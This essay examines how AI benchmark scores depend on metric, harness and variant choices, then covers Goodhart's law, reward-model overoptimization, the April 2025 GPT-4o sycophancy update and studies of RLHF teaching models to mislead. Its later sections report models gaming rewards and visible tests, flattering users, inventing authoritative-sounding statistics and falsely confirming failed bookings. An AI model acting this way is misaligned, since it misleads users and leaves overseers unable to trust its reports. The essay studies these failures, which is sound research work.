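Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong digits is 10(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰, which stays close to zero until p is fairly high and then rises steeply.

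| Chance of getting each digit right | Expected wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

A developer whose new model raises per-digit accuracy from 70% to 80% can truthfully announce that it solves almost four times as many problems, and a rival can just as truthfully say that it makes a third fewer digit errors.

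Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Performance seemed to jump when they required the whole answer to match, but improved smoothly when they counted how many symbols were wrong. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made sudden "abilities" appear in image-processing networks by choosing similarly harsh metrics.

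The harsh metric can still be valid. Jason Wei, who had led an influential paper on emergence, replied that an exact match is often what people care about. An invoice with one wrong digit, for example, is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that a sudden change in a model's score doesn't imply a sudden change inside the model, but a user may still find that the model became useful quite abruptly.

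In the ten-digit example, switching scales changes the size of the gap between two models but not their order, because fewer expected errors always means more perfect answers. The order can flip when errors cluster differently or an evaluator averages several tasks, as with the all-or-nothing scoring of GDP.pdf.

### The thing being judged

Some services route each request to whichever of several models seems best suited to it. In the earlier example, system X scored 90 on knowledge and 60 on coding, while Y scored 70 and 78. A service that always sends knowledge questions to X and coding questions to Y scores 90 and 78. It matches or beats both models on each test, so no choice of weights can put either ahead of it, even though it has no ability that X and Y didn't already have.

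Whether this service belongs in the ranking depends on what the ranking is for. A buyer would want to see it, because they can pay for the service as easily as for a model. For someone asking which laboratory trained the strongest model, putting the service at the top would be misleading. Real routers also make mistakes, which are part of the service but provide no information about X or Y.

The same problem arises with a single model's name. In OpenAI's launch table, the column headed "Claude Fable 5.1" covers different systems in different rows, according to its footnotes. Anthropic's Fable models sometimes refuse questions about medicine, biology or hacking. On HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark, OpenAI replaced Fable 5.1's refusals with answers from another model, Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, it filled the Fable columns with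 the scores of Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. It left Fable out of three science benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions.

Each decision makes some sense. Mythos gives a better idea of what Anthropic can build, and a mixture of Fable and Opus may be close to what a persistent user would end up with. But a hospital that can use only Fable gets no answer when Fable refuses. If OpenAI had counted refusals as failures, Fable would have scored lower, and the table would have been more useful to that hospital.

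### The conditions of the test

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its task, gives it tools, and decides how much of the earlier work it can still see. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined four models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released within a week at the start of September. The companies reported these scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents:

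| Model | Reported DeepSWE score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% |

Nobody ran all four models under the same conditions, though the table makes it look as if someone did. Marie traced many of the competitors' figures to other companies' announcements and to public leaderboards. She does not object to quoting a rival's published score when the set-up is the same. But a company may give its own new model the latest harness, the highest effort and a careful search for good settings, then compare it with an older or less favourable result for a rival's model.

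The same model can get very different scores on what appears to be the same test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3%. Marie thinks gaps this large probably come from differences in the benchmark version, tools, budget or scoring.

On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, Astra beats Opus 5 if the Opus 5 score comes from OpenAI, but loses if it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reported 75.4% for Opus 5, using tasks and grading that it had modified. OpenAI reported 70.2% for Opus 5 under the official settings, on the subset of tasks that works offline, and 72.6% for Astra. OpenAI's comparison is better because it kept the settings closer together, but a reader would have to find a footnote to know that.

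### Astra and the two harnesses

The largest effect of this kind in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation built it with a deliberately plain harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long, so Sol kept having to work out the game again.

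OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, as it does in its own products. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because they match how people use its models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on a set of unpublished games. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra's best score was 62.7%, for about $26,000. With a harness that uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and summarising, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, so the harness made more difference than the effort setting.

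OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9%, achieved with OpenAI's settings, next to Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and admitted that TNW had repeated the comparison without saying so. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With OpenAI's settings, the closest available comparison is 99.9% for Astra and 38.3% for Sol, though on different sets of games. Astra scored far higher than Sol either way, so the mixed comparison exaggerated a real improvement.

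Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is less secure. On the official leaderboard, Astra scored 62.7% and Opus scored 30.2%. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, then reported 99.95% with Opus 5 and completed every level. So Astra wins comfortably if every model has to use the same plain harness, but the two score almost the same if each can use the best harness built for it.

ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. Its standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model works with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both results, with labels. A researcher interested in what a model can work out unaided should probably look at the standard result, but a business that will use OpenAI's interface anyway has little reason to care how Astra performs without it.

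### Which version gets reported

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena, the website where people vote between anonymous models, before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers could keep weak results private, so the public saw only some of the scores.

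Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. A developer who called the copies version A and version B could have reported a 17-point improvement where there was none.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. Meta's announcement said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". That version was different from the one people could download, which came 32nd when Arena's operators later tested it. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to please human voters. Nobody disputed the votes or the method of counting them, but the score was for a different model from the one most readers thought they were getting.

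Developers have legitimate reasons to test many variants, and Arena's operators defended private testing as a way to find out which one people prefer. The winning variant may be the best, but its score will normally be too high, by an amount that is easy to estimate.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a developer has ten variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 70. Each measured score is off by some random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 60 and 80. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score among n variants is on average

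true score + k(n) × standard deviation

where k(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | k(n) | Average exaggeration, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |

The best of the ten variants therefore looks about 15 points better than it is, even though the developer measured every score honestly. Testing the winner again on fresh questions would remove the exaggeration, because its new score would average 70. Using more votes or questions per variant would reduce the exaggeration by lowering the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the best of ten would look only 3 points too good.

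The same choice can occur within one row of a results table. OpenAI reports each model's maximum score at any effort setting. In OpenAI's own harness, Astra's six ARC-AGI-3 scores averaged 98.3%, and the launch table shows the highest, 99.9%. The gain is only 1.6 points, and some of it may come from real differences in quality between the settings rather than luck.

Now suppose there is only one version of each system but ten defensible definitions of quality. Systems A and B are equally good on average across the ten, but A's lead varies between definitions with a standard deviation of 10 points. If A's developer compares the results under all ten and reports only the most favourable, A will appear about 15 points ahead on average. B's developer can do the same for B, and both will be telling the truth about the definition they chose. Even if A were 5 points worse on average, its developer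 could expect to find a definition that puts it about 10 points ahead.

Choosing a definition is harder to catch than choosing a variant. A lucky variant loses its advantage when somebody tests it again, but if A really is better under the chosen definition, its 15-point lead will show up every time, even when an independent laboratory runs the test. Repeating the test cannot reveal that the result would have been different under nine other definitions.

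Definitions of quality usually overlap, which makes the effect smaller. If the leads under any two definitions have a correlation of r, part of each lead is common to all ten and cannot help anybody choose among them. The rest has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − r), so the average gain from choosing the best of ten is

15.4 × √(1 − r)

The gain from choosing the definition is 10.9 points when the definitions have a correlation of 0.5, and 6.9 points at 0.8. The gain falls quite slowly as the correlation rises, so definitions that agree most of the time still leave room for selection. About 7 points is more than enough to change the result of a close contest.

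When models score closely, a small change in which benchmarks count can change which model is called the best. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra leads on three of the six coding rows in OpenAI's launch table: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and an internal test of database migration. It trails at least one Claude model on the other three, which are the two versions of FrontierCode and Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Its lead on DeepSWE is 0.3 percentage points, and the table omits Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which reportedly scored 75.4%. A different company could have used the same six rows to argue that Astra was not the best. To its credit, OpenAI published all six, so readers can compare them.

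Epoch AI tries to keep developers from skewing its index by publishing only good results. It runs evaluations itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, because those results appear whatever the outcome. Epoch still has to decide which benchmarks to use.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, two companies began to argue about how to define capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

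Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, would be about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Lower is better.

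Developers measure this after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

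Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it doesn't saturate the way a fixed set of exam questions does, and nobody has to grade an answer. It also showed a change in pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's perplexity figure had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

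Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind his objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
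|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Which models a limit blocks depends on whether it is set by log-perplexity (loss) or by capability score. A limit at a log-perplexity of 0.89 would block GPT-4.5 but not o3, while a limit at a capability score of 140 would block o1 and o3 but not GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for how capable a model is, but no maximum. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

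Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeats Kaplan's worry that a limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the pattern carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks that is far from certain, especially if the cap left companies with no other way to improve, but adds that halving the speed might be worthwhile.

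Other objections concern the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, make scores hard to compare. If a passage has a total loss of 30 and one tokenizer divides it into 30 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.0. If another tokenizer divides it into 25 longer tokens, the average is 1.2, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. Companies also use different test data, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves.

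OpenAI measured perplexity on its own computer code, so the philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models might look better only because their training included more code. Ivanov's data are some evidence against this, because perplexities on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the main result barely changed with the choice of text. Because these definitions of quality are correlated, there is little to gain by choosing one over another, at least among open models.

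But Kaplan's main objection is to the definition itself, so changing the text won't answer it. Perplexity is close to an ideal measure for questions such as how fast pretraining is improving, but it leaves out about half of what matters for questions such as whether a finished model is too dangerous to build on without better safeguards. Pachocki's plan already allows for other measurements, so the two positions are closer than the reaction to them suggests. Kaplan wants three: a score for the finished model's capabilities, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

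Kaplan's capability score also depends on choices. According to the summary page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch's public ones. Outsiders therefore cannot recompute the 127 and the 149, just as they cannot recompute perplexity on OpenAI's private code. Each company has proposed a measure that it is in the best position to calculate. That is a reason to want outside access to both measures, and Kaplan does propose auditors inside the laboratories. But it is not evidence that either company chose its measure to make itself look better.

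### Telling revision from gaming

Evaluators have to be able to change a definition, because some definitions turn out to be bad. A definition's history can help distinguish an honest revision from a self-serving one, though no single sign is reliable.

It matters when the definition was chosen. OpenAI published its case for keeping a model's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 on 29 July, more than a month before it launched Astra, so it didn't invent the argument to defend Astra's score, but it had already seen Sol's poor result. Meta described its Arena model as experimental in the same announcement that advertised the model's score, and the result for the downloadable version came only later.

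Who gains from a revised definition is weaker evidence of gaming, because people with a stake in a result often understand the test best. OpenAI stood to gain from the new settings, but it was right that the old ones threw away information its products keep. A revision that weakens the reviser's own case deserves more trust. For example, Chen and colleagues weakened the most dramatic findings of their own paper when they stripped the formatting marks and added composite numbers.

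The most useful sign is whether whoever changed the definition also applied the new one to the old results. Chen and colleagues did, so readers can see both the 10% and the 70%. ARC Prize reports Astra's results under both harnesses. OpenAI gave Sol's score before and after the change in July, but in September it used the new settings for Astra and left Sol's score at 7.8%.

None of these signs would reveal that a company looks hard for faults only in the tests it does badly on. Every correction it makes can be justified, and its results will still drift upward. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score was surprisingly low, and might have taken much longer to examine a harness that made the score surprisingly high.

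## What happens when a system is optimised for the chosen definition?

A developer can optimise a system for a chosen definition of quality by training it, or by generating many outputs and keeping the ones that score best. A higher score often means better output, especially at first. But some outputs score well for reasons that have little to do with what the developer wanted, and these become more common as the developer optimises harder for the score.

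### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (as quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

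Strathern's version is too strong if taken literally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount for every output. A grader who gives every answer five points too many still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answers does no harm. Optimisation becomes harmful when the error is larger for the outputs it favours.

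*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the collapse of the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal "which the optimizer intends", and distinguishes four variants.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as the developer did by publishing the best score among ten equally good variants.

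The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for unusual ones. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells how researchers trained a GPT model to produce text with positive sentiment. Among ordinary texts, a higher sentiment score presumably went with a more cheerful answer to the prompt. But descriptions of wedding parties scored very high, so the model learned to steer its text towards a wedding whatever the prompt.

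In the causal variant, someone raises the score without improving quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which changing the prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to mimic the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by the evaluator METR on leading models that exploited visible test cases or the testing software instead of doing the task. A more familiar example is a developer who tunes a model to please a leaderboard's voters.

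These labels are easy to apply too freely. Ulurmak and Kurban call the four variants "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom alone does not show which mechanism produced it. The wedding parties, for example, could be causal as well as extremal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't feel like something the original law was about. That seems right, since Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, and in the simplest regressional case the relationship doesn't collapse.

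### Quality plus noise

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus random noise. Both follow a bell curve around zero, they are independent, and they have the same variance. An output then scores 2. It might have a quality of 2 and no luck, or a quality of zero and a lot of luck, but since quality and noise vary equally, each accounts for half of the score on average. The expected quality is therefore 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which with averages of zero is

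expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances this is 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of quality, it would be 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

A buyer who expected a quality of 2 will be disappointed, but choosing by score was still sensible because expected quality still rises with the score. An output that scores 4, for example, has an expected quality of 2. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score accordingly.

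The reassuring result depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, score and quality can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose a judge model has a fault that adds 10 points to one output in a thousand, regardless of quality. Among 10,000 outputs, those that triggered the fault will take almost all of the top ten or so places, although on average they are no better than the rest.

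### How people's choices become a target

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which one they will choose. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores have a 50% chance each, and if A scores 2 points higher, it has an 88% chance. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

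Until that last step, the reward model only predicts what people will choose. Training turns its score into a target and pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answers that nobody ever compared. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as a lossy compression. People care about truth, tone, safety and much else, but the reward model reduces all of this to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Replacing the reward model with an automatic checker, such as a test for correct final answers, only partly solves this, because the checker doesn't assess how the language model reached the answer.

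Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics both take an output and return a score for how good it is. Early researchers used word-overlap metrics as rewards, and got models that wrote clumsy text full of the right words. Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of citations cross between the two fields, and argues that each field repeats mistakes already known in the other.

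### When more optimisation makes things worse

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a seemingly useful reward can go wrong. In it, a model can respond to a prompt with one of three outputs.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
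| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks fine in ordinary use. It puts the good output above the mediocre one, and the hack hardly ever comes up. Now suppose the developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n. The averages follow from the table:

| Outputs generated (n) | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
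| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

At first, generating more outputs makes the mediocre one less likely to be selected. With 100 outputs, however, there is an 87% chance that at least one is the hack, and the hack is always selected if it appears. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the system was steadily improving.

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments with GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

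They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gains and β measures how quickly they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero, meaning no net gain from the optimisation, at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve falls back to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the shape was not an accident of the fit.

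Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the original model helped less than hoped and worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant, because well-behaved noise could not have caused it.

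The models are old, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Later work has also shown that the curve is not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can improve steadily, decline immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

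### A legal model that stopped answering

More recently, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a deliberately bad reward in *Better Call Reward* to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and total words, and ignored whether the answer was right. The researchers told the model to end each response with a line giving its answer.

| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
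|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The reward rose steadily during training. Accuracy collapsed, almost entirely because the model stopped answering most questions. When it answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but that figure is based on only about 35 responses. On a smaller set of questions, it got one out of five right. It is therefore unclear whether the model's legal ability changed.

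It is also unclear whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and by the end of training most of them reached that limit, which may simply have cut off the last line. Sahoo and Shenk did not rerun the trained model with a higher limit, which would have settled the question. Either way, a client would have received more legal-sounding text and usually no answer. They used one model and one training run.

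Sahoo and Shenk also built a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to detect responses that look lawyerly whether or not they are right. After training, its average rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and almost every response scored near the maximum, so it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. In practice, the score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing. A second check, on whether citations looked plausible, passed all 12 case names extracted from one set of responses. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic has to be independent of the reward it is supposed to monitor, and that only a case database can show whether a citation is real.

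### Length, style and votes

Optimising a model for people's votes can reward it for writing longer answers. Fradkin and colleagues found that the average Arena user preferred longer answers even when accuracy was equal. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the Stack Exchange websites produced longer answers of lower quality.

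In 2024, Arena's operators introduced a correction for style, described in the post *Does Style Matter?*. Their ranking comes from a statistical model that estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses. To estimate how much style contributed to those wins, they added to the model the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length mattered by far the most, with a coefficient of about 0.25, compared with 0.03 or less for each kind of formatting. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

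Judge models have the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be brief and 64.3% when it was asked to be wordy. They then estimated what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though this is imperfect evidence of accuracy because Arena's voters also liked long answers.

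Neither correction distinguishes padding from useful information. A long answer may win because it is more informative, and subtracting the effect of length then penalises the model for that. The corrected ranking shows which model would win if style were equal. That is reasonable to want to know, but the lost customer in the cancellation example has good reasons to care about length and might prefer the uncorrected ranking.

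### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI later said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, even though each change had looked beneficial alone. A thumbs-up is evidence that an answer pleased the user. Answers often please users because they are good, but they can also please users by agreeing with them.

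Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model on the basis of the favourable results. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured roughly the same thing as the thumbs-up button.

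This is the clearest public case of a widely used model getting worse because it was optimised for approval. It is less clean as an experiment than Gao and colleagues' work because OpenAI combined several changes in the update and did not publish how much the clicks contributed, and outsiders cannot rerun the training.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Flattery is fairly easy to notice. It would be worse if training for approval taught models to make errors that people cannot see, and Wen and colleagues tried to test for this. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained the models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then asked people to judge the answers to 250 questions for each task, without telling them which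 version of the model had answered.

The 35 judges for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. People also accepted many more wrong answers:

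| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward built from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that sounded authoritative. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own simple tests, which the code passed. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A more readable program from the untrained model failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, and these became more accurate and misled people far less often.

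Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages in the reading task so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it did not reward correctness, and a model could improve its score only by making its answers sound right.

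Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Arena-based reward with the full passages and a newer model. As the reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The short passages therefore did not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

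*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that such cuts are common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

That fairly describes some human evaluation, but it narrows the finding. The experiment shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when the reward is computed without access to the truth. It provides little evidence of how often this happens when developers give the reward model the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in real products. Their criticism affects the programming result less, but that result rests on ten evaluators.

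Like a hurried person, a judge model can pass work that only looks successful. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a small judge model grade simulated customer-service conversations, where an agent may politely confirm a booking that failed. The judge passed 17.3% of failed runs with a generic rubric and 11.5% with a rubric derived from runs whose real outcomes were known. This is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues call it "roughly half". Because it comes from just three runs, it is only weak evidence that checking a rubric against outcomes helps.

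### How this differs from choosing the definition

Goodhart's law concerns the gap between a goal and its proxy, while selective definition concerns which goal somebody declares. If the subscription company defines a good reply as one that keeps the customer, it has chosen a goal that suits it. If it instead defines a good reply as one that helps a determined customer to cancel, but measures this by how few customers write back, it has chosen a reasonable goal and a poor proxy.

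Someone can change a result by defining quality selectively, without changing any system, as the dispute over GPT-4's code showed. Goodhart's law, by contrast, needs some kind of optimisation or selection. The outputs that score highest are then different from before, and the proxy is a worse guide to their quality than it was for the old ones.

Wen and colleagues could expose the gap between approval and correctness because they could check the output against the right answers, but no such check will expose a favourable definition.

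Goodhart's law can operate even when no one is trying to mislead anybody, whereas selective definition requires someone who wants a particular result. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal to improve its model, and Sahoo and Shenk's model had no audience.

### Can a proxy fail if nobody agrees what quality is?

If Gallie was right that informed people can disagree about quality forever, it may seem that a proxy for quality can never fail. A measurement of a table can be wrong because the table has a length. If a reply has no agreed quality, thumbs-up clicks can't mismeasure it, and anyone who says the proxy failed in the GPT-4o update is only stating a preference for a different definition.

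Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a proxy only has to fail against the goal the optimiser intends. The objection assumes that it has to fail against a standard everyone shares. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already prohibited sycophancy before the April update. The update failed by that standard, and a user who only wanted encouragement can accept this while disagreeing with the standard.

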